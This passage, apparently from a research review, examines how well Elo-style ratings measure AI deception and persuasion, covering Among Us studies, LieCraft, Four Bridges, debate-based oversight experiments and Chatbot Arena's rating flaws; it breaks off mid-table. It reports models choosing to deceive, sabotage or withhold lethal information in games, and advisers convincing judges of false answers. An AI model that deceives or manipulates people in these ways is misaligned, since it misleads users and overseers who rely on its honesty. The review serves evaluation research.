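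The thesis uses "Elo" to mean the log-odds of a model's win rate in a role, which, unlike standard Elo, doesn't adjust for the strength of its opponents. Cross-play covered only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of a crewmate model with an impostor model, so some models may have had easier opponents than others. With Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill, which do adjust for opponents, the correlation between crewmate ratings and detection skill drops from 0.81 to less than 0.5. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.44 is at the edge of what chance could produce. The evidence that ratings work for detection is therefore weaker than the 0.81 suggests.

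What else correlates with a high impostor rating also depends on which of the three methods is used. The correlation with how far impostors agreed on whom to vote for was 0.50 under the win-rate method, 0.09 under TrueSkill and −0.27 under Bradley-Terry. The link with deceptive efficacy is weak under all three, but the three sets of ratings can't all be good estimates of the same underlying ability.

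Some of the thesis's own figures also conflict with its conclusion, because impostors' win rates and ratings tended to rise with deceptive efficacy. In self-play, the correlation between win rates and deceptive efficacy was 0.65, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as "essentially flat". When Mirakhor split the cross-play results by the number of players, impostor ratings had an average correlation of about 0.31 with deceptive efficacy and 0.36 with the survival score across the four versions of the game. In both versions with a single impostor, the correlation with deceptive efficacy was slightly higher than the correlation with survival.

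The self-play figure could reflect poor detection rather than skilled lying, though. An impostor in self-play has to fool copies of itself, so a model that is bad at detecting impostors will win more often as one and raise less suspicion, even if it lies no better than other models. The thesis gives enough correlations to correct for this. With detection skill held constant, the correlation between winning and deceptive efficacy falls from 0.65 to about 0.16, while the correlation between winning and the survival score falls from 0.60 to about 0.41. This supports Mirakhor's view that surviving and killing matter more than talking.

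Many entries in the cross-play records of what players believed probably don't belong there. In these games, between a fifth and two-fifths of a crewmate's fellow players are impostors. The share in the self-play records is about 29%, which fits, but in the cross-play records it is only 2 to 6%, and there are roughly ten times as many entries per game. Mirakhor uses the belief records to show that players' stated beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that a stated 70% turns out right about 70% of the time. In the self-play records, which look more trustworthy, the stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The detection scores behind the correlations are too low to have come from the same faulty records, so the correlations may be unaffected.

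Even a high crewmate rating doesn't mean that a model is good at spotting liars in any absolute sense. Mirakhor writes that "detection is solved", on the grounds that detection skill predicts crewmates' win rates well. Crewmates won 74% of self-play games overall, but they won more than 90% of the games with one impostor, and only 46% and 65% in the two versions with two impostors. In those harder versions, the models' detection skill averaged 0.75 and 0.78. That is no better than guessing, since someone who knew only the number of impostors, and gave every other player the same probability of being one, would have scored about 0.77 or 0.78.

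The thesis still gives good reason not to treat an impostor's rating as a measure of how well the impostor talks people out of suspecting it. It doesn't show that ratings miss deception in the broader sense, which includes hiding and pretending, but nobody has shown that they capture it either.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

In the 2025 study, better models were better at deceiving but not at detecting. Mirakhor found the reverse. Between the smallest and largest open models, average detection skill in self-play rose from 0.80 to 0.83, and the crewmates' win rate rose from 64% to 83%. Deceptive efficacy fell from −0.05 to −0.10. Part of that decline again comes from playing against copies, since a larger model's impostor has to fool larger crewmates. But in cross-play, too, detection improved with size and deception didn't.

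One likely cause is how Golechha and Garriga-Alonso filled their teams. Each game had five crewmates, usually played by a mix of models, and two impostors. If every player contributes equally to its side, the same gain in skill would move a model's Deception Elo two and a half times as far as its Detection Elo. A model that improved equally at both would therefore appear to have improved mostly at deception. In Mirakhor's cross-play games, one model played the whole crew, so its skill at detection had its full effect on the result. This difference could account for much of the flat Detection Elo without either set of games being wrong.

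The help that impostors get in AmongUs-X probably matters too, because it prevents most of their blunders. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's players kept free-form notes. When Mirakhor tested notes of this kind, players made false claims about their own movements at a rate of about 65% per meeting, compared with 8% when the simulator organised their memory. In the 2025 games, an impostor could therefore outperform others just by remembering where it had been and not confessing. Reasoning models should do well at that, so their high Deception Elo may be due as much to making fewer blunders as to lying better.

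The studies also used different measures and different models. The 2025 claim is about wins and Mirakhor's is about changes in belief, so better models could win more often as impostors without lowering suspicion any further. About half of Mirakhor's models were open, many of them small, and Mirakhor tested neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor the full version of DeepSeek R1. Running the same models in both versions of the game, with and without the help, would do much to settle the question.

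The two studies do agree that a model needs a separate rating for each role. Mirakhor tested 37 pairs of models in which the two models swapped roles, and in 26 of them the crewmates came out ahead whichever model played them. A single rating per model could represent this if crewmates also received a fixed bonus, although Mirakhor argues that no single number per model could. But if role usually decides who wins, an overall rating that ignores roles will mostly reflect how often each model played the easier one.

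### Evasive answers rarely helped

In a third study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) looked at what impostors said and whether it helped them win. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. They then used another model, Gemini, to sort the deceptive statements into falsehoods, omissions and equivocation (vague answers that mislead without being plainly untrue).

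About 91% of the deceptive statements were equivocation and only 2% were outright falsehoods. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training makes models less likely to say false things but doesn't stop them from being vague. None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won. One more equivocation left the odds of winning unchanged (odds ratio 1.00). The number of impostors and whether the crewmates threw people out did predict the result, while the amount of talking made little difference.

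This fits Mirakhor's claim that impostors don't win by talking. But impostors were more evasive in games with more ejections, perhaps because they were under more suspicion. If players mostly become evasive when they are in trouble, evasive talk could help them and still show no overall link with winning, much as medicine can help people even though those who take it tend to be sicker than those who don't. Only an experiment that varied how evasive the impostors were could rule this out. The study also covers just one fairly weak model, so it can't show whether ratings would separate good liars from bad ones.

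Results from deception games depend heavily on the version of the game. Impostors won most of Milkowski and Weninger's games, but crewmates won about three-quarters of Mirakhor's self-play games. Both studies used games with one or two impostors (Milkowski and Weninger also tried three), but they differed in the models, the prompts and the amount of help. A Deception Elo from one version of Among Us therefore can't be compared directly with one from another.

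### Assigned roles and chosen deception

In all these games, the rules make some players impostors. That is a sensible way to measure capability, because everyone in the role has a reason to try, but it reveals little about propensity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that Among Us requires deception to win, but consider it a good stand-in for situations where deception would help an AI agent reach its goals. However, an agent in those situations could still choose to be honest, while an impostor in Among Us can hardly do so without losing.

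Two newer games let the model decide whether to deceive. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), players choose whether to cooperate on missions or secretly sabotage them, in settings such as childcare, hospitals and loan decisions. Olson and colleagues tested 12 models and separately scored how often each chose sabotage, how well it deceived, and how accurately it accused others. A single rating would combine how often a model chose sabotage with how well it deceived. All 12 models were willing to act unethically and lie to reach their goals.

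*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has no hidden saboteurs. Four models have to spread themselves across four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" that deducts a point. One player knows which room that is and can warn the others or keep quiet. The instructions don't tell this player to deceive anyone, but they do tell it that its knowledge is secret, and they tell every player to maximise its score.

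The researchers tested eight recent models, each as the informed player in 49 runs. Overall, the informed player behaved deceptively in 73% of runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The rates showed no pattern by company, and within the Claude and GPT families the more capable models were not more honest.

These rates depend on a broad definition of deception, which includes staying silent while another player heads for the death room. Direct falsehoods about the rooms or about what the player knew were the main behaviour in only one of the 392 runs. Two of the Claude models most often suggested the death room to another player, which most people would count as deception. Grok 4.6 usually only withheld what it knew, so its rate would be much lower for someone who thinks players in a competitive game have no duty to volunteer information.

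A small change to the prompt sharply reduced deception in six of the eight models. Casey and colleagues told all four players that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90% of runs to none, and Claude Opus 5 went from 100% to 18%. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived most of the time. Telling the informed player that the room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only for Opus 5.

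One added sentence presumably didn't change how well Sol can deceive. A Deception Elo from games with assigned roles would be the same in both versions, so it couldn't have predicted either the 90% rate or the zero rate. Each rate does measure propensity, but only in that version. Casey and colleagues warn that their rankings could change with the incentives, the number of players or repeated play.

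Ratings based on results wouldn't have revealed the deception in Four Bridges either, because an honest model and a deceptive one could finish with nearly the same score. The informed player ended up alone in a food room, the best possible outcome, in 91% of runs, and this figure varied little between honest and deceptive players. The other players often doubted honest warnings, and those who voiced doubts walked into the death room about twice as often as those who didn't.

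## What do ratings of persuasion show?

A persuasion rating shows how often a model wins arguments in front of a particular judge, but not how far it would move anyone's opinion. A high rating isn't necessarily a bad sign, since in the best-known experiment judges became more accurate when higher-rated models debated. Most of the evidence comes from such debates, which AI safety researchers study as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people checking them. Other researchers measure how much people's opinions change after they talk to a model, and in those studies the gaps between models look much smaller.

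### From a debate to a rating

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tests whether a judge who lacks the facts can learn the truth from models that have them. Two models read a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. They argue for opposite answers over three rounds, each writing at most 150 words per round. The judge, who hasn't read the story, picks an answer based only on the arguments. The models can quote the story, and a tool marks which quotations are genuine.

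A debater wins if the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides the second time. If debater A wins 80% of debates with one set of answers and 40% with the other, its win rate is the average, 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters built from four language models. Some debaters wrote several arguments and submitted the one that another model picked as most persuasive, while others revised their arguments after criticism. The researchers ran a Swiss-style tournament, a format common in chess that pairs competitors with similar records. Each debater played only four matches, whereas playing every possible pairing would have taken 190 matches in total. GPT-4-Turbo judged every match.

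Each debater also received one rating for arguing for the correct answer and another for arguing for the incorrect one. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

The advantage matters because it predicts how often the judge will be right. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. If C is the model's rating with correct answers and I its rating with incorrect ones, the formula for Elo ratings gives

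judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400))

When GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, the judge was right 76% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 rating points. Human judges were right 88% of the time, or about 350 points. Without debate, the model was right 48% of the time and humans 60%.

### One adviser instead of two debaters

Khan and colleagues compared debate with a set-up they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for the incorrect answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In consultancy, human judges were right 78% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 54%. As advisers became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the advisers improved more at arguing for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

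Some of this decline is a matter of arithmetic. If an adviser convinces the judge in a share c of cases when it is right and w when it is wrong, then

adviser's win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge's accuracy = (1 + c − w) / 2

If an adviser argues for the correct answer half the time, and wins 90% of those arguments and 60% of the others, it wins 75% of the time overall and the judge is right 65% of the time. If those win rates rise to 95% and 85%, the adviser wins 90% of the time overall, but the judge's accuracy drops to 55%. If the adviser always wins, the judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing at random. The models were already good at arguing for correct answers, so they could improve mostly by getting better at arguing for incorrect ones. In debate, a higher win rate doesn't have to make the judge less accurate, because one debater's win is the other's loss and each can point out the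 other's mistakes.

A high rating from debates is a poor danger signal on its own, because a model could gain the same 100 points by getting better at finding the quotation that proves a true answer or by getting better at making a false answer look true. The separate rating for incorrect answers is more useful, but it still comes from debates in which an opponent and a quotation checker help expose falsehoods. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

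People who ask a chatbot for advice usually don't hear from an opposing chatbot, so consultancy is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. The most important number in consultancy is w, the share of cases in which the adviser convinces the judge of something false. If w rises faster than c, listeners are getting worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Weaker results on other tasks

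The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges may not hold far beyond reading comprehension. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) rated five debaters on a wider range of questions, including mathematics and logic. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage wasn't clearly larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On tasks where only the debaters could see the source text, debates between higher-rated models made the judge somewhat more accurate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less.

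Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't see the text depends more on what the debaters say. If so, the same models' persuasiveness ratings would differ more when the judge knows less. Their test was also limited, because a trend is hard to see with five debaters and the rated debates had only opening arguments, so nobody could rebut a false claim.

Their other experiments support the worry about lone advisers. When the adviser could choose which answer to argue for, it convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. The judge was usually right because the adviser was right most of the time, but the judge was poor at spotting when the adviser was wrong.

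*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) later found a much stronger link. The researchers gave a single model many debating strategies, rated them in tournaments, and replaced the worst with variations on the best. In one experiment, a strategy's rating had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy. But that experiment used only ten questions, and it included a group of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In another run, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the 20 rounds of selection, but strategies from a category called "Deception" overtook them in the last two. So a link between ratings and accuracy across all strategies doesn't mean that the top-rated ones are honest.

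### Arguing against one's own view

Many of the questions people argue about have no agreed answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used such questions to compare how well models argued for and against their own prior views. The study asked four models for their views on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides of each question in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall rating (+111), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (+13). All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior views.

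Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Haiku, may have shared the debaters' prior views. It chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model was arguing for it. The debaters often agreed with one another too. For example, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared these preferences, a model arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the side the judge favoured.

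Another of their results fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which model wrote them or what that model believed, and it rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The models may have argued better for views they didn't hold and still lost the debates. Repeating the debates with judges who hold the opposite views would help settle whether this explanation is right.

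### The choice of task

*Persuasion Arena* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) publishes Elo ratings of language models on persuasion tasks from a dataset called Transuasion. Persuasion here means doing well on those tasks. The site can show a rating for each task, but by default it shows an average. An average makes sense if a model that is good at one kind of persuasion is usually good at the others.

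Recent evidence suggests that persuasion tests often disagree about which models are most persuasive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, models tried to convince a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, they played a con artist asking for donations. Seven different models came first in at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave reliable results was only 0.25, and it was zero among the five most advanced models. The study left out tournaments, so it doesn't test pairwise ratings directly, but those ratings also depend on what the organisers ask the models to do.

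Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of the five tests of honest persuasion and among the bottom two in all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of the manipulation tests, it refused to play. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Sol may have complied mainly on the easier claims, so the 91% could overstate how persuasive it is. Still, a contest that counted refusals as losses could badly underrate the persuasive ability of a model like Sol.

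### Does Chatbot Arena reward persuasion?

Chatbot Arena may unintentionally measure persuasion. Visitors often can't check the answers they compare, so they may vote for the one that sounds more convincing. A 2025 argument for this view was based on how fast the ratings were rising. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) had used Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of general capability and modelled them as a straight line over time. According to the argument, that line rose by about 159 points a year, and models released in mid-2025 were above it. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, had also done badly in tests of whether a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. Models may therefore have been gaining votes by becoming more persuasive.

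The argument included several other explanations. Reasoning models might have improved faster than earlier models, the true trend might never have been a straight line, or changes to the site might have made old and new ratings impossible to compare.

As a simple test, the table applies the same formula to the release dates of two newer models, as listed by Epoch AI, and compares the results with ratings from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

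| Model | Rating predicted by the trend | Actual rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1375 | 1418 | +43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1384 | 1455 | +71 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1406 | 1442 | +36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1485 | 1505 | +20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1540 | 1506 | −34 |

Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is still slightly above the line, but Fable 5, from June, is well below it. Their ratings differ by one point, while the trend predicts a difference of about 54. Two models from one company can't establish a new trend, and changes in the site's scale could also have affected their ratings. But the excess that the argument was meant to explain doesn't seem to have lasted, which makes it more likely that the straight line was wrong from the start.

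Even a lasting excess would be weak evidence, because better answers win votes too. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, ranked models by their success in debates judged by a model, and the ranking was generally consistent with Chatbot Arena's. The two rankings would agree if Chatbot Arena rewarded persuasion, but also if more capable models were better at both debating and answering questions. The second explanation is plausible, since Dementaviciute and colleagues found that most of their tests of honest persuasion gave rankings close to those from ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction following. A direct test would measure how often voters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain correct one, on questions with known answers.

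### Measuring changes of opinion

The most direct way to measure persuasion is to ask people for their opinion, have them talk to a model, and ask again. Researchers compare the change in opinion with the change in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model that persuades nobody scores 0 on this measure, whereas a pairwise rating has no true zero.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments about immigration and the minimum wage. It measured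 the share of people who supported the model's position afterwards, so its figures can't be compared directly with the first paper's.

| Model | Effect in percentage points | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | Average agreement (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | Average agreement |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | Average agreement |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | Average agreement |
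| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | Share in support (Chen and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | Share in support |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | Share in support |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | Share in support |

Within each study, the best and worst of these models are only 3 to 7 points apart. Larger models did slightly better, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that ten times as much training compute would add 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size, differed by about twice that, presumably because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

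Instructions to the model could matter even more. Chen and colleagues told some models simply to persuade and told others to rely on information. GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four newest models (20.4 points) when told simply to persuade, but the smallest (11.0) when told to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 with the instruction to use information. The uncertainties are large, but a persuasion ranking based on only one prompt could easily put the wrong model first.

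In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that people were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with how much people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This makes it more plausible that Chatbot Arena's voters also reward convincing errors, though the study's participants were discussing politics rather than choosing between two answers.

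The 2026 study covered 18,978 conversations and compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the fundraisers. When people could give up to £1 of real money to charity, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers did. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. They concluded that AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could supply in a short time.

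When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The debates that produce persuasion ratings end when the judge picks a winner, so they can't show whether a model's influence would last.

### Do winning arguments change minds?

Researchers could test how well ratings predict changes of opinion by rating several models in contests and then measuring how much each one changes real people's minds. Two studies come close to this.

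In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates. Raters chose a winner and gave their position before and after each debate. Llama won 51% of the time, and raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they picked as the winner. This suggests that winning is linked to persuading, but the same people made both judgements, and raters who changed their minds may have picked the winner to match. Because the study tested only one model, it also can't show whether a larger lead means a larger change of opinion.

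Dementaviciute and colleagues tested 15 models, but only on simulated listeners. Some of their tests measured change in the listener's beliefs, some the quality of the argument, and some the listener's actions. The average correlation was 0.13 between tests that measured the same thing and 0.30 between tests that measured different things. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the belief-change tests all measure one distinct quantity.

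Judges may also favour qualities that don't change minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people's ratings of how effective a message seems may overestimate how much it persuades. The same problem applies when judges pick the more convincing of two arguments.

### Why can a large lead mean a small difference?

Even if judges always looked for the right thing, a model could win most comparisons while moving opinions only slightly more than its rivals. Suppose model A moves opinions by 12 points on average and B by 10. Judges compare the two models' arguments and pick the one they think would persuade people more. If their error in judging the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, A's chance of winning is

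P(A wins) = Φ(2/s)

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The 2-point difference stays the same throughout the table below, but A's rating lead depends on how noisy the comparison is.

| Comparison | s | A's chance of winning | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise judges compare the arguments | 2 | 84% | 290 |
| Less precise judges compare the arguments | 10 | 58% | 55 |
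| Each model talks to a different person, and the one whose listener moves further wins | 28 | 53% | 20 |

The last row assumes that changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points across people, so the difference between two people's changes has a standard deviation of about 28 points. Some people are more stubborn than others, and this variation is much larger than the difference between the models. Judges who read both arguments avoid this problem and can identify the more persuasive model far more reliably. Pairwise comparison is therefore a sensitive test of which model is better, but it is a poor measure of how much better that model is at changing minds.

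In a real example, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders. They estimated each human's average effect and found that a new persuader from any of the groups they studied had less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI's average. If contests were decided on those averages, AI would lead by more than 1,200 Elo points. Yet the best individual human changed opinions by only 4 points less than AI did, and when the researchers contacted people again months later, AI's lead over human persuaders as a whole was 1.5 points.

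## How much does a rating depend on the opponents and the judge?

An unchanged model's rating can shift by a hundred points or more when its opponents or the judge change. The choice of opponents matters because real contests usually don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they did, it would make little difference. The judge would matter even then, because different judges pick different winners. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which researchers have studied far more closely than any contest in deception or persuasion.

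### When opponents affect only the precision

Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, and B beats C in 70%. Each win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points, so under the Bradley-Terry model A leads C by 294 points and should beat it 84% of the time. If A does beat C that often, every schedule that links the three models gives the same ratings in the long run, even one in which A never plays C.

The schedule affects how quickly the ratings settle. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) shows how the size of the error depends on who has played whom. The standard error is about 35 points when two evenly matched models have played each other 100 times, but about 110 when they have never met and are connected by a chain of ten such pairings. More games would reduce the error.

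### When strengths don't add up

Now suppose A beats C only 60% of the time. There is still no cycle, since A usually beats both of the others and B usually beats C. But A's direct results against C imply a lead of 70 points, while the results through B imply 294, and no set of three ratings can match both. The fitted ratings therefore depend on the schedule:

| Games in the record | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
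|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 147 | 147 | 294 |
| All three pairings equally often | 72 | 72 | 145 |
| A–C ten times as often as the others | 40 | 40 | 81 |
| A–B and A–C only | 147 | −77 | 70 |
| A–C and B–C only | −77 | 147 | 70 |

To get the second row, recall that the fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. For every three games, one in each pairing, A wins 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 on average, B wins 1 and C wins 0.7. If B's strength is 0, then by symmetry A's is x and C's is −x, and x has to satisfy

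1 / (1 + e^(−x)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) = 1.3

The solution is x ≈ 0.417, or 72 Elo points, so A leads C by about 145 points. At these ratings, A should beat B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, which is the reverse of what happens.

In the last two rows, the fit even gets the order wrong. When A is the shared opponent, the fit ranks C above B because C loses to A less often. When C is the shared opponent, it ranks B above A. The fit gets the order right only when the shared opponent is B, the middle model.

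This matters because some popular leaderboards compare every model with one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a version of GPT-4. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a tournament in which 20 models all faced each other, and the resulting ranking was closer to Chatbot Arena's than AlpacaEval's was. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the improvement was small, at 1.4% on one measure of rank correlation and 4.2% on another. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that a mediocre shared opponent works best, measured by how well the resulting ranking matches one from all pairings or from human judgements.

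### Transitive, not additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) that many real games are transitive but not additive. In a transitive game, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In an additive game, A's rating lead over C must also equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

Elo can misrank players in a transitive game even if everyone plays everyone equally often. Suppose the first player beats each of the other two 55% of the time, while the second beats the third 95% of the time. The second player wins more games overall, so Elo rates it 77 points above the first, even though it usually loses to the first. If the third player leaves, the first leads the second by 35 points. A persuasion contest full of weak debaters could likewise favour a model that beats them easily over one that narrowly beats everybody.

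Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

A player with a high v beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses more reliably to stronger ones. If every v is 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A general version of this method can also represent cycles. In tests on tables of win rates from many games, it predicted a hidden 20% of the entries from the rest more accurately than Elo on average, and its advantage was largest in games with strong cycles. On data from strong human players, it represented chess as fully transitive when the data included only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive.

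Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it for all eight. But a large enough data set can reveal a departure too small to matter, and the departure on Chatbot Arena is probably small. Even with about 1.5 million votes on 129 models, their standard test did not detect a departure, and they rejected Bradley-Terry only after changing the test. A method that used each pair's past win rate, without assuming that strengths add up, also predicted the votes slightly worse than Elo did.

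Ratings may depend even more on the opponents in deception contests, but there is too little data to tell. In Mirakhor's cross-play games, for example, most of the possible pairings never took place.

Tang, Wang and Jin also proved that if opponents are drawn evenly from the whole pool, the Bradley-Terry model ranks players by their overall win rates in the long run. This is the right order if a better player always does at least as well as a worse one against the same opponent. With an uneven schedule, the order can be wrong even when this condition holds, and more games won't correct it.

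### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena scheduled contests very unevenly in 2024 and early 2025. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

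"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for finding that companies could test several unnamed versions of an unreleased model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. That count is approximate because the researchers identified private models by asking each one who had made it.

The highest of several noisy ratings tends to be too high. In a simulation by Singh, Nan and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. They also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models on the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

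LMArena, the company that then ran the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argued that the simulation confused luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

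LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck seems about right. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical versions would on average be rated a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. The 17-point gap between the two identical copies is also consistent with chance, since its standard error was about 15 points.

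Even without luck, selecting the top-rated version can mislead, because the version that Chatbot Arena's voters like best may not be the best at anything else. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a company would want a low rating instead. It could test 27 versions and publish only the lowest deception rating, so the organisers would need to publish every result.

### Busy models and retired ones

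The site also showed some models much more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. If strengths add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, the extra contests only make those models' ratings more precise. Otherwise they also change other models' ratings, which depend more on results against the models shown most often.

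Frequent contests also give a company more data on what voters ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a model as its judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of contest without becoming more capable in general.

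Retiring models can also distort the ratings. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated four models answering two types of question, with one type gradually replacing the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its rating still reflected mostly the old questions. In a second simulation, seven models played only some of the possible pairings, and the fitted ratings put the bottom four in the wrong order. The researchers invented the win rates and strengths, so the simulations show that such errors can happen but not how large they were on the real site.

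The site has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model privately before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also reweights contests when it calculates ratings, and says this keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears.

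That claim is too strong if strengths aren't additive. In the three-model example, giving every pairing equal weight would bring A's lead over C from 81 points back to 145, but only if A and C had played each other. Reweighting can't make up for the missing games between a model that left the pool in 2024 and one that arrived in 2026. Even the 145-point lead could change if a fourth model joined A, B and C.

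### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues ran their search for influential votes on several sets of contests, and refitted the ratings each time to confirm that the leader had changed. The table shows how many results they had to remove from each set.

| Contests | Judge | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
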